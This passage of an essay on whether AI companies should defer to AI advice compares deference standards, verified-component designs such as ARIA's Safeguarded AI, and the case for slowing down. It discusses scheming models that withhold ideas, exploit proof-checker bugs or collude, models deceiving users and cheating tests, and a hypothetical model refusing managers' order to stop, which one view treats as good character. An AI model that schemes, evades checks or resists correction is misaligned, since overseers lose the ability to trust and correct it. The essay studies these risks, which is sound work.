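A more serious difficulty is that the minimum capability needed for deference might already be dangerously high. Good judgement in areas with little data may require an AI to learn from a few examples as efficiently as the best human experts. If it could also study far more material than any person, it might quickly become superhuman at most things. Greenblatt guesses that deference doesn't require such efficient learning, but he isn't confident and has no particular solution if it does. In that case, there may be no period in which an AI is good enough to defer to but still weak enough for people to test safely.

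### The Basin of Good Deference

Greenblatt hopes the first AIs that people defer to will be good enough to improve matters, though he doesn't expect them to be perfect. He says that AIs are in a "Basin of Good Deference" if they are aligned, wise and competent enough to make their successors more so, without taking over or causing a catastrophe along the way.

Successive generations of AI might correct small failures, much as a ball in a bowl rolls back towards the bottom after a small push. Without that tendency, the failures would accumulate. If each handover from one generation to the next had an illustrative 1% chance of going irreversibly wrong, the chance of getting through twenty of them would be about 82%. The risk need not build up like this if each generation finds and repairs the flaws it inherits. People could also fill some gaps at first, for example by making strategic decisions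 until later AIs are good enough to take over.

Greenblatt feels fairly confident that something like this basin exists, but says it is unclear how it works or how easy it would be to reach. Work on improving a successor's wisdom is itself hard to check, so an AI that did plausible but shallow work might appear to be inside the basin while its successors got worse.

Staying in the basin takes additional safety work. Redwood Research uses the term "deference-goodness tax" for this extra effort as a percentage of the effort needed to make AIs more capable. If capability research takes 100 units of effort and staying in the basin takes another 50, the tax is 50%. Greenblatt thinks the tax could be negligible, or safety could take ten times as much effort as capabilities. He expects the tax to fall eventually, because safety work should gain more from abundant AI thinking, relative to computing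 power, than capability work does.

In practice the tax is a delay, so the company needs a lead over less careful developers and other outside dangers. The AIs could extend that lead. Greenblatt's examples include promoting better policy and either coordinating with foreign adversaries or sabotaging them, which gives some idea of the authority he has in mind.

He estimates that after a good start, the AIs would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks with a small or moderate lead, such as one month. He puts a question mark after the 90%, which is a judgement rather than the output of a model. The estimate also does not account for how likely a good start is. If a company had a 60% chance of a good start, and a bad start always ended in failure, the overall chance of success would be only about 54%.

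The biggest condition on the 90% is that Greenblatt mostly assumes someone has dealt with scheming separately. He also assumes away other problems that could make tests badly misleading, such as outsiders tampering with the training data. On the industry's default path, he thinks somewhat more of the risk comes from AIs that are insufficiently aligned, wise or competent than from schemers. But for a careful developer with months of lead, he thinks scheming probably accounts for most of the remaining risk. Ordinary commercial pressure won't solve scheming, because a schemer that waits for its moment is just as pleasant to work with until then.

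### Clymer's four arguments for trust

Clymer asks whether handing decisions over to the AI would be safer than continued human oversight, not whether it would be safe in absolute terms. Human overseers can leak secrets, make mistakes or stop paying attention to alarms, so he doesn't assume that keeping them is the cautious choice.

His two conditions are that the AI must be more capable than those people at everything relevant to the job, and more trustworthy, meaning that it is about as safe as it appears. He expects capability to be fairly easy to test. For example, a company could leave the safety research of 2024 out of an AI's training data and see whether the AI rediscovers the results. Trustworthiness is harder to test, and he offers four arguments that a company could combine.

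The most direct argument is that the AIs are well enough aligned and will stay that way until the job is done. If they have behaved more safely than human staff in similar work, and weren't faking it, it would be odd for their behaviour to change drastically when the real job starts. Behaving safely includes watching for signs that other AIs are drifting, so a group that starts out well aligned should help keep itself that way. This is close to Greenblatt's basin, and Clymer also uses the ball and bowl analogy, though he admits he doesn't know whether it holds. The argument also depends on the AIs not sharing the same weaknesses, since one bad philosophical argument might persuade a thousand identical copies.

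Another argument is that automated safeguards might prevent serious harm for a while even if the AIs' motives are poor. Clymer considers this brittle and would use it only as an extra layer of protection.

The argument most relevant to contained advice is about the value of further human work. A contained AI could do the equivalent of several years of research on whether to hand over, while people sample the records to check whether it considered particular objections or ran particular experiments. Eventually they might conclude that more research under human supervision would hardly change the answer. Clymer recognises that the AI could withhold its best ideas, a problem Carlsmith also raises. Even if more research wouldn't change people's minds, they may not have good reasons for their decision, since a team can run out of useful questions while the risk is still 30%.

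Finally, a company could give AIs reasons to behave well. It might promise them a share of the benefits of AI, or let trustworthy successors reward them later for good work. Many people who don't care deeply about their employer's mission still do their jobs properly because they want to keep them. This would work with AIs only if they believed the company's promises and wanted something it could provide. Clymer thinks incentives give less assurance than the other approaches.

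The four arguments are probably less independent than they seem, because a capable scheming AI could both pass the tests behind the alignment argument and leave the crucial idea out of the research. Clymer was still optimistic in 2025 that developers could make a strong case for handing over decisions within a couple of years. Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in the comments, asking how people who cannot recognise good alignment advice could train an AI to give it.

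### Whether recent models already know what is good

David Dalrymple, known as davidad, now believes that much of the alignment problem is easier than he once thought. Until 2026, he directed a British research programme built around not trusting powerful AI. In January 2026, he debated his change of view in writing with Gabriel Alfour, who runs projects that help people coordinate on slowing AI down.

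Davidad claims that the leading models learned the "natural abstraction" of what it means to be good somewhere between GPT-4 and Anthropic's Opus 4.5. A natural abstraction is a concept that independent minds would tend to discover, because it captures a real pattern. If goodness is such a concept, a model that has learned it might correct some of its creators' moral errors instead of only repeating their opinions.

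Until about 2012 he thought that an AI with superhuman abilities in every area would also be superhuman at morality. Then DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to play board games at a superhuman level by playing against itself, with no human values involved, which suggested to him that an AI could be strategically capable without being moral. He still believes this is possible, but he now thinks that the most efficient way to build a strategically capable AI involves learning nearly all human concepts, including morality, and finding more coherent versions of them.

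According to The Cognitive Revolution's summary of its July 2026 interview with davidad, he thinks models have something like an axis from good to evil, and that learning from human writing starts them slightly on the good side. In his account, training in which an AI judges answers by written principles moves them further towards good. Rewarding a model whenever an automatic test accepts its answer can teach it to cheat the test, and moves it towards evil. He contrasts Opus 4.5 with OpenAI's o3, which he calls a pathological liar. The comparison fits his explanation, but the two models differ in too many ways for it to show which part of training mattered.

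In a companion conversation, also from January, davidad discussed how far the claim goes with tutor vals, a pseudonymous board member of the French Centre for AI Safety. Davidad distinguishes between a model that has learned the concept, one that acts on it by default, and one that acts on it even when someone is trying to corrupt the model. He also distinguishes being fully good from being in a basin where self-improvement would probably make a model fully good. He thinks current models are in the basin, so he favours letting AIs take a larger part in improving themselves. This goes further than Greenblatt, who asks what it would take to reach such a basin. In January davidad still put the risk at 5–8% and called it unacceptable. By July he put the chance of catastrophe below 5%, down from more than 70% in 2022.

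Alfour replied that models regularly deceive him, in conversation and when he uses them to write code. Davidad agreed. He compared the models to a calculus student who understands differentiation but still makes mistakes in an exam, and blamed adversarial instructions and the rewards used in coding training. This explanation is reasonable, but it makes the theory harder to test, because honest behaviour is taken as evidence of good underlying character and dishonest behaviour as evidence of bad training. It would be more convincing if developers changed the coding rewards and the deception disappeared.

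In the comments under their *Dialogue*, Alfour objected to Davidad's recommendation that people learn to spot increasingly subtle deceptions and push back on them. Alfour argued that when people stop finding deceptions, this is better evidence that they have reached the limit of their ability than that the deception has ended. Davidad said that he still finds subtle deceptions every day but can see a more truthful tendency underneath. Another commenter raised a separate problem, that a model may know what "good" means and not care. A scheming model might need to understand goodness very well to imitate it.

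Alfour also objects more broadly to reasoning far beyond what people can check. He thinks people reason well about a world one or two changes away from the present one, but badly when they change many things at once. A society run by self-improving AIs is many changes away. He would also expect goodness, if it were as natural a concept as the integral in mathematics, to have a standard definition, and whole classes of moral problems to have accepted solutions. Davidad pointed out that people found the area of a circle many centuries before anyone defined integrals formally. He predicts that much of the confusion about classic moral dilemmas will have dissolved by 2032, but a company deciding about its next model can't wait that long.

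Ivan Vendrov sees a dilemma in davidad's change of view. If davidad is right, technical alignment is basically solved, and the remaining work is to scale up the good models, help them coordinate and hold back the bad ones. If he is wrong, models have persuaded one of the people who best understood the danger that it is safe to let them improve themselves, which is itself alarming. Vendrov suggests keeping a reserve of safety researchers who do not talk to models.

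Both halves of this dilemma seem too strong. An expert can misjudge a model without being persuaded by it. And even on davidad's account, current models don't act well reliably enough for work on alignment to end. The dilemma also leaves out the position of Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), which says that more capable models are also better aligned on several measures, but that the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes.

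The evidence is also hard to share. Davidad bases his view largely on long conversations with models, and told The Cognitive Revolution that he "can't even transfer the evidence". Anthropic's Fable 5, which wrote the introduction to that episode, agreed with one of davidad's moral claims. But it said its agreement would be equally expected whether models had grasped something real about goodness or were just very good at reflecting what wise-sounding people approve of. If both explanations predict such answers equally well, no number of them should change anyone's view of which explanation is true.

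### Enough evidence to let the AI decide

Suppose the company now asks whether its model should decide, without human approval, when and how to train the successor.

Greenblatt would want separate reasons to believe that the model isn't scheming. He would then test its judgement on problems that resemble the real ones but are easier for people to check, such as long research projects in a field people already understand. He would also study whether the model still behaves well as tasks get longer and harder to supervise. A trial could last a fifth as long as the real job, though checking a multi-year project in a confusing field might take people years. He doesn't expect such tests to give high assurance.

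He thinks a company should defer if that looks better than the alternatives. If the company put the risk of disaster at 40% with deferring and 60% without it, he would presumably favor deferring. He says that if too little time is left, it could make sense to defer as a last resort even to AIs that are probably scheming. A company's decision to defer might therefore be better evidence that its alternatives are bad than that its AI is trustworthy.

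Clymer's standard is also relative, since the model has to be more capable and trustworthy than the people who would otherwise oversee the work. A relative standard is easier to apply than an absolute one, but a company with careless staff could meet it sooner than one with careful staff. He does say that checks on AIs should be much more strenuous than checks on people, because people understand AI failures far less well than human ones.

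Davidad gives more weight to a model's wisdom over long and varied conversation, and to whether successive models are improving. He considers Opus 4.7 and 4.8 steps in the wrong direction and Fable 5 a return to the right one, so even on his view a company would need evidence about the particular model it has. Like Alfour, he would not rely on current models' claims alone in critical systems, and would require the models to use formal verification tools. He also thinks some people should remain uninfluenced by AI so they can help decide what counts as good. A company could act on that by asking people who rarely use the model to judge its recommendation separately from daily users.

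Greenblatt and davidad disagree about corrigibility, and more testing would not settle the disagreement. Suppose the authorised managers tell the model to stop preparing the successor, and it refuses because it sincerely believes that stopping would do harm. Greenblatt would count that as a failure, because he wants people to be able to correct the AI even when it disagrees. Davidad opposes training AIs to be corrigible because he thinks it teaches them that they have no say in what happens to them. He might see the refusal as a sign of good character, if the reasons were good. The company would need to decide which kind of AI it wanted before it could say what evidence would justify deferring to the AI.

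Alfour would not hand the decision over to an AI on any evidence now available. He wants people to make changes a few at a time and check the results in the world. He also thinks it is wrong to create entities much more powerful than people, even if they might turn out to be kind.

The model might also decide that the company should wait. Greenblatt describes leaders who would rather have a 90% chance of building superintelligence themselves, with a 30% chance of AI takeover, than a 20% chance of building it with no risk of takeover. They would probably follow a trustworthy AI's advice to go ahead but overrule its advice to slow down.

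## The case for building from narrow verified parts

Anyone who asks one general AI what to do next has to trust its judgement to some extent, even if people sign off on the answer. Some researchers would instead divide the work into roles, each with a narrow task and outputs that people or simple programs can check. If the checks are good enough, nobody has to establish the motives of whatever produced the outputs.

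*The Open Agency Model*, by the Oxford researcher Eric Drexler, relies mainly on how people arrange the roles. David Dalrymple (davidad) developed a stricter version in which the important outputs come with mathematical proofs. He has since come to think well of recent models' character.

### Roles instead of a single adviser

Drexler would arrange AI systems much as human organisations arrange people to build factories or develop drugs, with some proposing plans while others criticise them, choose between them or carry them out. He calls the result an open agency. Much of the older writing about AI risk instead imagines a single agent that has its own goals, plans internally and then acts on its plans, which Drexler thinks is a poor model for large projects.

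In the successor example, several models would each draft a training plan, and other models would look for faults in the drafts. People would choose a plan after AI systems compared the options and advised them. Separate agents would then carry out the plan in small steps, each with a budget and a deadline. Monitoring systems would report to staff, who could revise the plan as results came in.

Drexler argues that building from narrow verified parts makes some familiar safety problems easier. The goal is part of the request, so people can change it by writing a different request, without having to overcome an agent that is defending the old goal. A model also has to write out its plan because a different system will act on it. People can reject a poorly explained plan, since they would discard most drafts anyway.

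The tasks here are narrow, but the systems doing them need not be. Drexler says explicitly that dividing the labour doesn't limit each system's competence to its own task, and that very capable general models could fill any or all of the roles. The same model might draft a plan in one session and criticise a plan from another source in the next.

In 2023 Drexler worked the idea out for language models under the name "role architectures". A public chatbot has to behave well whatever anyone types, which is extremely hard to ensure. A model with a fixed role, known inputs and a short list of permitted actions can go wrong in far fewer ways. Drexler would run most tasks as separate episodes that all start from the same fixed model, so that nothing carries over between them. Where a task needs lasting memory, he would keep it in a form people can audit. He assumes models that usually do roughly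 what people want and occasionally make serious mistakes, and he would limit how much depends on any one output.

The arrangement would fail if the parts worked together against the people in charge. In his January 2025 essay *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler argues that developers can make such collusion a losing strategy by using many different systems with competing jobs. He concludes that nobody needs a breakthrough in alignment before applying very capable AI to safety problems. That is a strong conclusion to rest on elementary game theory. The argument also addresses only collusion, and critics that never communicate can still share a mistaken assumption, like the ten papers that Bowkis and colleagues imagined.

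A commenter on the original proposal guessed that the cross-checking would take ten to twenty times as much hardware per answer. Another asked what the scheme adds to the ordinary practice of giving an organisation AI tools. Drexler might not mind that question much, since he says in the 2025 essay that the pattern is so general it "shouldn't even need a name".

### The Open Agency Architecture

Dalrymple's Open Agency Architecture, published in December 2022, divides the work more sharply. Some systems help people build a model of the world, and people state their requirements in terms of that model. Other systems search for a plan that would meet those requirements. Before anyone acts on the plan, a formal check establishes whether it meets them in the model. DeepMind's game-playing program MuZero already separates a learned model of the game from the search for good moves, though its model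 was not designed for people to read.

The proposal depends on two hypotheses. One is that people can build a model that they understand as well as they understand existing science, and that still covers enough of the world to end the most dangerous period of AI development. The other is that they can identify a set of features that is simple enough to understand, and that avoiding those features would make human survival very likely. Dalrymple found both plausible. He also thought that if either was false, people would find out before deployment, so the attempt would fail without causing a catastrophe.

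Nate Soares's objection to Drexler also applies here. Soares argued that if people split intelligence into separate services, either the services will be too weak to matter or one of them will be a general intelligence that poses the whole alignment problem. Dalrymple accepted that the planning part might be that capable, but answered that the specification would direct it and the formal check would catch plans that departed from the specification. He acknowledged that this was a compromise, because he would have preferred a way to trust AIs as virtuous moral agents but feared that nobody would find one in time.

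### The original Safeguarded AI design

By February 2024 the proposal had become a government programme at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple (2024) set out its founding thesis in *Safeguarded AI*, and ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page now lists the programme at £59 million.

The thesis begins from a complaint about ordinary safety testing. A developer can put only a finite set of questions to a model, and users will ask different ones. If a test finds a problem then there is a problem, but a clean result is weak evidence that none will appear later. Dalrymple wanted a guarantee that covers an infinite family of plausible starting conditions. For a controller that balances an electricity grid, the design works roughly like this:

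1. Experts and AI systems build a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, including how weather, demand and power lines affect one another. Teams of people audit the model, because every later guarantee depends on it.
2. People write a specification in the terms of the model. It might put a ceiling on the probability that the controller injures someone who would have been unharmed if it had done nothing.
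3. An AI proposes a controller, the program that will make the decisions.
4. An AI searches for a certificate, which is a proof or other checkable evidence that the controller meets the specification in the model.
5. A gatekeeper checks the certificate and lets the controller operate only within the limits that the certificate covers.

Even then, the real grid may stop behaving like the model. The design therefore includes a monitor that compares incoming data with the model while the controller runs. If verification of the main controller fails, a backup controller takes over. The backup performs less well but has stronger guarantees in a wider range of situations.

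The first step is unusual, but the second requires it. A requirement that mentions only an AI's inputs and outputs can't express physical harm. Proving that a controller won't injure anyone requires a model that includes people and the ways a power cut could hurt them.

Dalrymple wanted to try this first on problems that scientists already understand and that are predictable in principle, but are difficult mainly because they have many interacting parts. His candidates included grids, supply chains and clinical trials. Training a successor model safely would not have qualified, because there is no settled science of how training shapes an AI's goals.

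He also hoped the programme would change what governments thought possible. In a simple game-theoretic model, he supposed that people expected this route to safe AI to take 30 years and yield 3% of the profits of unconstrained AI in the meantime. On those terms, nobody would have a reason to sign an agreement to pursue it. If a successful demonstration changed those expectations to 13 years and 6%, joining would be each player's best choice as long as the others joined too. Countries might then agree to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees.

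### Why an untrusted AI can do the search

In this design, AI systems that nobody fully trusts write the controller and find the proof. This is less reckless than it sounds, because checking a proof is a very different job from finding one.

Suppose a battery warms up in use. Every minute it loses half of its excess heat, measured in degrees above the surrounding air, and its controller then adds at most 10 degrees. The specification requires the excess to stay at or below 25 degrees. Simulating a million runs would leave infinitely many others untested.

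An AI proposes a certificate consisting of one number, 20. If the excess is at most 20 degrees now, then a minute later it is at most 20/2 + 10 = 20 degrees. So an excess that starts at or below 20 degrees stays there forever, and therefore below 25, whatever the controller does within its limits. The check takes one line of arithmetic and covers every possible run. If the AI had proposed 15 instead, the same arithmetic would have given 17.5, which is more than 15, and the checker would have rejected the certificate.

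It makes no difference whether the AI found the number 20 by insight, by luck or while plotting against its developer. A single number won't be enough for realistic systems, and the certificate may be a complicated function learned by a neural network. In *Safeguarded AI*, the revised thesis she published as programme director in May 2026, Nora Ammann expects such certificates to work for systems where writing one by hand would be hopeless. The AI does the computationally demanding search, while the checker stays small enough for people to trust. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for cybersecurity proposals, summarises this as "speed from AI does not require trust in AI."

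A scheming AI can still pretend to have found no proof, much as a scheming adviser can keep its best idea to itself. It can also exploit a bug in the checker, which is why ARIA lists proof checkers among the software it would like teams to verify. And if many controllers meet the specification, it can pick one that behaves badly in a way the specification doesn't cover. But if the checker is sound, the AI can't get a false proof accepted. Plain advice has no equivalent protection, since a persuasive argument for a bad training plan may get past everyone who reads it.

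The same property is useful in training. Dalrymple points out in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof has to hold for all cases, whereas a model can learn to pass a set of tests without solving the underlying problem. Rewarding models for valid proofs should therefore reduce this kind of cheating.

### A forecaster and a scheduler

Dalrymple's certificates typically have the form "if A holds at the start, then the probability of B at a later time lies within certain bounds". People can link such claims when the conclusion of one is the assumption of another. Here is an invented example with two parts.

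A forecaster predicts tomorrow's electricity demand. Its developers have proved that if the temperature stays between −5°C and 35°C, actual demand will be within 5% of the forecast, except with a probability of at most 0.0001 per day. A scheduler uses the forecast to decide which power stations run and where the electricity flows. Its developers have proved that if the temperature stays in that range and demand is within 5% of the forecast, no power line will overload, except with a probability of at most 0.0001 per day.

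Write A for "the forecast is accurate to within 5%" and O for "a line overloads". On a day in the temperature range, the two proofs give

P(not A) ≤ 0.0001 and P(O | A) ≤ 0.0001.

Every overload happens either on a day with an accurate forecast or on a day without one, so

P(O) = P(O and A) + P(O and not A).

The first term is at most P(O | A), because P(O and A) is P(O | A) multiplied by P(A), which can't exceed one. The second is at most P(not A), because overloads on days with bad forecasts can't be more common than days with bad forecasts. Hence

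P(O) ≤ 0.0001 + 0.0001 = 0.0002 a day.

Nothing in this derivation requires the failures to be independent. It treats every bad forecast as if it caused an overload, so the bound survives even if one storm upsets both programs at once. The same reasoning extends to a year in which every day is in the temperature range. Adding the daily bounds gives 365 × 0.0002 = 0.073, or 7.3%, however the bad days cluster. (If the days were independent, the bound would be slightly lower, at about 7.0%.)

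A 7.3% chance of an overload each year is not obviously acceptable. To reduce it to 1%, the developers would have to make each part about seven times as reliable. The joint bound also rises with the number of parts. If a hundred parts were linked in this way, each with a daily failure probability of at most 0.0001, the joint bound would be 1% a day. After a hundred days it would reach 100% and be useless. The true risk might be much lower, but nobody would have proved it.

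The two claims also have to fit together exactly. Suppose the forecast is 1,000 megawatts and the scheduler's proof covers demand of up to 1,050 megawatts, which is 5% above the forecast. If the forecaster's developers measured the error as a share of actual demand instead, a forecast of 1,000 could go with demand of up to 1,000/0.95, or about 1,053 megawatts. Both teams would say "accurate within 5%" and both proofs would be valid, but the scheduler's proof would not cover demand between 1,050 and 1,053 megawatts. A person could easily miss this gap in a written report, but a proof checker would catch it because the joint proof would fail.

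### Where the guarantee stops

One July the temperature reaches 41°C. People turn on every air conditioner they own, demand is 12% above the forecast, and a line overloads. The forecaster's and scheduler's proofs are both correct, but they cover only days up to 35°C.

The size of this gap depends on how often the temperature falls outside the range. If that happens one day in a hundred, and nothing is known about what happens then, the best overall bound is 0.01 + 0.0002, or 1.02% a day. The assumption about temperature accounts for about fifty times as much of this bound as the failures within the range, so proving the forecaster ten times as accurate there would hardly change the total.

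A monitor would help in this case because temperature is easy to measure. The system could switch to a backup plan before the heat arrives, perhaps by paying factories to shut down for the afternoon. Other assumptions are harder to monitor. If thousands of households install batteries that all charge at midnight, the old model of demand may gradually become inaccurate without any single reading looking alarming.

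The other kind of gap is in the specification. Suppose the scheduler keeps a line within its limit by cutting off a district that contains a hospital. There is no overload, so the system has done what its developers proved it would do. A capable AI searching for a cheap controller may well find this one, even without ill intent, because disconnecting people is a very effective way to reduce demand.

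Dalrymple's preferred kind of specification, which refers to injuries and not only to power lines, would rule that controller out if someone had thought to include the hospital and its patients in the model. It also has to be clear what "doing nothing" means as a baseline, which isn't obvious for a scheduler whose absence would leave the whole grid without a plan. Once someone notices a missing harm, they can add it and ask for a new proof. But the checker can't detect the omission, because it compares the controller only with what people wrote down.

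### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

The alignment researcher John Wentworth objects more generally that people can understand a system's parts and how they are connected without understanding the whole. He understands how a transistor works, how to wire transistors into a processor, and how to write and train a neural network that runs on it, but he still doesn't know what is going on inside the trained network.

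Wentworth thinks the same is true of safety. Transistors are harmless tools, but if dangerous AI agents are possible at all, someone can build one out of transistors. Checking that every logic gate in a computer works correctly would do practically nothing to stop the program from being malicious. He therefore doubts plans that break a difficult task into pieces small enough to oversee. The more pieces there are, the more of the problem lies in how they combine. A commenter on Drexler's proposal similarly worried that competition for larger budgets could push an organisation of AIs in a bad direction even if each agent were mostly aligned.

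The grid example partly answers this. The developers state one property of the whole system, that no line overloads, and derive it from claims written to fit together. They don't infer that the system is safe just because the forecaster and the scheduler are each safe. One of Wentworth's commenters gave much the same reply in general terms. He said engineers already build enormous systems that people can understand, so combining the parts is mostly a matter of engineering effort. He was more worried that systems nobody understands might be easier to build and just as powerful.

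But the hospital is a good example of what Wentworth has in mind. Each part meets its specification and the joint proof is valid, yet the combined system hurts people. "No overload" carries over from the parts to the whole because somebody defined it and proved that it does. Nobody can do the same for "safe", in the sense people usually care about, without first defining it.

Loops between the parts cause further trouble. If the scheduler raises prices when the forecast is high, and customers respond by using less, the forecast becomes wrong because the scheduler acted on it. The forecaster's proof may have assumed that the schedule doesn't affect demand, while the scheduler's proof assumes an accurate forecast, so each proof depends on how the other part behaves. Developers can sometimes get round this by reasoning one time step at a time, but they can't simply add the two error probabilities.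 In 2024 Dalrymple listed how to derive global safety from the safety of the parts as one of the open questions for his programme. Researchers were still working on it in 2026, when Ammann's reading list included an April paper by Capucci and Myers on combining stability proofs for systems whose guarantees depend on one another.

Wentworth himself accepted a commenter's suggestion that a fairly large network of parts could avoid the worst outcomes if the connections between them were good and produced few strange interactions. He doesn't think natural language connects parts well, because too much gets lost in it. That seems to me a bigger problem for Drexler than for Dalrymple.

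The models in a role architecture mostly exchange plans and criticisms in words, while the parts in Dalrymple's design exchange mathematical claims. A checker can establish whether one claim satisfies the assumptions of the next. Drexler responds in his later synthesis, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, that the structure can make results trustworthy even when individual parts are unreliable. Wentworth's point that a whole can differ from its parts is consistent with this but gives no reason to expect it.

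### ARIA's change of course

Safeguarded AI no longer follows its original plan. ARIA had intended to give £18 million, almost a third of the programme's budget, to a single organisation that would adapt frontier models for modelling, proving and control. Shortly before applications were due on 1 October 2025, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select nobody. They stopped after ARIA's chief technology officer asked what would happen if they did.

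Dalrymple explained the decision in November 2025. For a year, every new frontier model had been more capable than he expected. He now thought general models would soon acquire many of the skills he had planned to pay for, so a dedicated team would add much less. He thought it better to invest in tools those models could use. His leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control.

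Ammann made the new direction official in her thesis of May 2026. The £18 million went to the tools, which include a shared store of models, specifications and proofs that many AI agents can work on at once. She also wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely, and that the programme would instead focus on making society more resilient to AI, starting with cybersecurity.

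Cybersecurity suits the method better than most subjects. ARIA argues that the behaviour of code on a network is bounded and that people can, in principle, describe it completely, which is not true of a city in a heatwave. But limiting the method to code leaves out attacks that trick employees, exploit badly configured systems or tamper with suppliers. ARIA estimates that proofs could address only 30–40% of the cost of cyberattacks.

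The call offers £20 million. Three to six teams will build and verify security-critical software, and one independent team will attack the results. Each eight-week cycle has six weeks of building and proving, a week of attacks, and a week for choosing the next target. The attacks are included because a specification may be incomplete or an assumption may fail in practice. In *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone*, a letter from June 2026, Ammann concedes that getting specifications and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard". A week of determined attack is a sensible way to look for these problems. It works because a team can break a firewall, learn from the failure and try again two months later.

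The change suggests that the original design was too slow. Its author hoped to persuade governments to wait 13 years, but models were exceeding the author's forecasts every few months. The change does not show that the design was unworkable, since ARIA never funded the full version.

### How far the two strategies now overlap

The revised programme and the advisory strategy both use a capable general AI that people don't fully trust, and neither relies on its good intentions. Drexler's version is even closer to the advisory strategy, because people in an open agency choose between plans with the help of AI advisers. A company would be following both strategies if it asked several contained models for training plans, had other models criticise the plans and left the choice to its staff.

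Verified parts could also improve containment. ARIA's possible targets include the software that runs AI models, and it hopes for isolation barriers with proofs of their security. A company could use such barriers to contain its own AI adviser. Ammann also wants planning tools whose recommendations come with guarantees that people can check against a formal model, though only some questions allow this.

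The verified approach also needs advice. As AI takes over the search for proofs, people turn to the specifications and the assumptions beneath them, and Ammann expects AI to help write those too. An AI that drafts the grid's specification could leave out the hospital by mistake, through shallow work or on purpose, so people would judge its draft much as they judge any other advice. Ammann plans tools that show them hidden assumptions and awkward cases, so that a small team can direct a much larger fleet of agents. She acknowledges that the benefit of AI here still depends on how aligned and reliable it is, and she treats it as an open question whether frontier models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

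The remaining disagreement is about questions nobody can yet specify, such as whether the successor will be safe to rely on. Under the advisory strategy, the company asks the model such questions anyway and looks for other reasons to believe its answers. Under the agreement Dalrymple originally hoped for, the company could have used the successor only inside systems with quantitative guarantees. ARIA no longer expects that agreement in time, so the company remains free to ask the model such questions.

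## The case for slowing down, and what delay costs

The company could also decide not to train the successor. If it can't show that its adviser deserves trust or that the new model would be safe, it could keep using the systems it can manage. In *Keep the Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should require every company to make that choice.

### Tools and the triple intersection

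Aguirre defines artificial general intelligence by three properties: autonomy (independence of action), generality (broad scope and adaptability) and intelligence (competence at cognitive tasks). He would prohibit systems that match or exceed top human ability in all three at once, which he calls the "triple intersection". He calls most other AI "tool AI".

*Engineering the future*, a chapter on the Keep The Future Human website, gives the example of a bot that bids in auctions, which is autonomous but neither general nor very capable. Another example is DeepMind's AlphaGo, which was superb at one board game and useless at anything else. Systems that combine two of the three properties (autonomy, generality and capability) can do more, and Aguirre would allow them only with major efforts to manage the risk. He thinks tools can still be dangerous, and compares them to a chainsaw rather than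 a pet tiger.

A contained adviser comes close to the limit Aguirre would set on AI systems. It is general and capable, and he includes passive, general "oracles" among the systems people should keep building. But containment only restricts what a model is allowed to do, so a model that can work as an agent becomes autonomous as soon as someone changes its permissions. His scheme would probably let the company consult its adviser, but not use the advice to build an autonomous successor that matches top experts at everything.

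His argument doesn't depend on a high estimate of the risk, because a society that waits can still build such a system later, once it knows how to do so safely, but can't undo a loss of control. Meanwhile, tools could deliver most of the benefits by helping existing scientists and doctors. Solving alignment wouldn't remove every reason to stop, because an obedient superintelligence could still concentrate power in very few hands or provoke a war between countries that fear each other's lead.

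A strong objection to relying on AI advice is that the staff may not be able to check it. They ask the adviser whether the successor is safe because they can't tell for themselves. A "yes" they can't check gives them little to act on, and trusting it is a bad idea when the decision can't be reversed.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) describes how a government-run project could stop by default. Before each new stage, staff would have to make a positive case that it is safe, and development would halt if a model crossed risk thresholds set in advance. Both technical staff and leaders could call an emergency pause. A lack of evidence would therefore stop the project, whereas under Greenblatt's comparative standard, a company without good evidence picks the least bad option, which might be to carry on.

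Two steps in Aguirre's argument are weaker than the rest. The first is that people keep the option of building later on their own terms, which is true only if nobody else builds first. The second is that tools are "probably manageable", which he said only of tools comparable to the best systems of early 2025. Models have since gone far beyond those, so a company that stopped today would stop at a level he hadn't assessed.

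### Why people become the bottleneck

Stopping is hard partly because even a small amount of human work soon limits how fast a whole project can go. Suppose a research project would take people 100 days, but they keep only 10% of the work and AI does the rest 50 times faster. People still need 10 days, and the AI needs 90/50 = 1.8 days. The project takes 11.8 days, which is about 8.5 times faster.

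In general, if people keep a share h of the work and AI does the remainder k times faster, the overall speed-up is

1 / (h + (1 − h)/k).

By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer design, if people must do 10% of the work on a project, AI can make the project at most 10 times faster. A 100-day project would still need 10 days of human work even if the AI's work took no time.

| Share of work people keep | Speed-up if AI is 50 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 500 times faster | Upper limit |
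|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 8.5 | 9.8 | 10 |
| 5% | 14.5 | 19.3 | 20 |
| 1% | 33.6 | 83.5 | 100 |
| None | 50 | 500 | None |

A manager who wants more speed will soon look at reducing the human share of the work instead of speeding up the AI. If people do 10% of the work and the AI is 50 times as fast as they are, making the AI ten times faster speeds up the project by only 16%, while halving the human share speeds it up by 71%. The last cuts to the human share are the most tempting. With the AI at 50 times human speed, going from 10% to 9% adds 0.8 to the speed-up over an all-human project, but going from 1% to nothing adds more than 16. The temptation also grows as models improve. Removing people who do 10% of the work makes the project about 6 times faster if the AI works at 50 times their speed, and about 51 times faster if it works at 500 times their speed.

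Pistillo and colleagues illustrate the problem with Anthropic's report that its Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. One engineer can keep several sessions going, so the figure doesn't mean that the company loses 80% of its possible progress. The formula likewise assumes that each step waits for the one before.

The arithmetic also treats all human work alike. Reading every code change takes many hours, but deciding whether to train a successor might take very few. A company that kept only 1% of the work in human hands could still reach two-thirds of the full speed in the 50-times case. So companies don't have to give up human authorisation to get most of the speed, but they do have an incentive to make authorisation quick, which encourages rubber-stamping.

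### The less careful competitor

A company might accept all this and still fear that if it waits, someone worse will build the successor. Pistillo and colleagues note that frontier companies expect an early advantage to compound into a lasting lead once models help build their successors, so any delay seems to risk giving a rival that lead.

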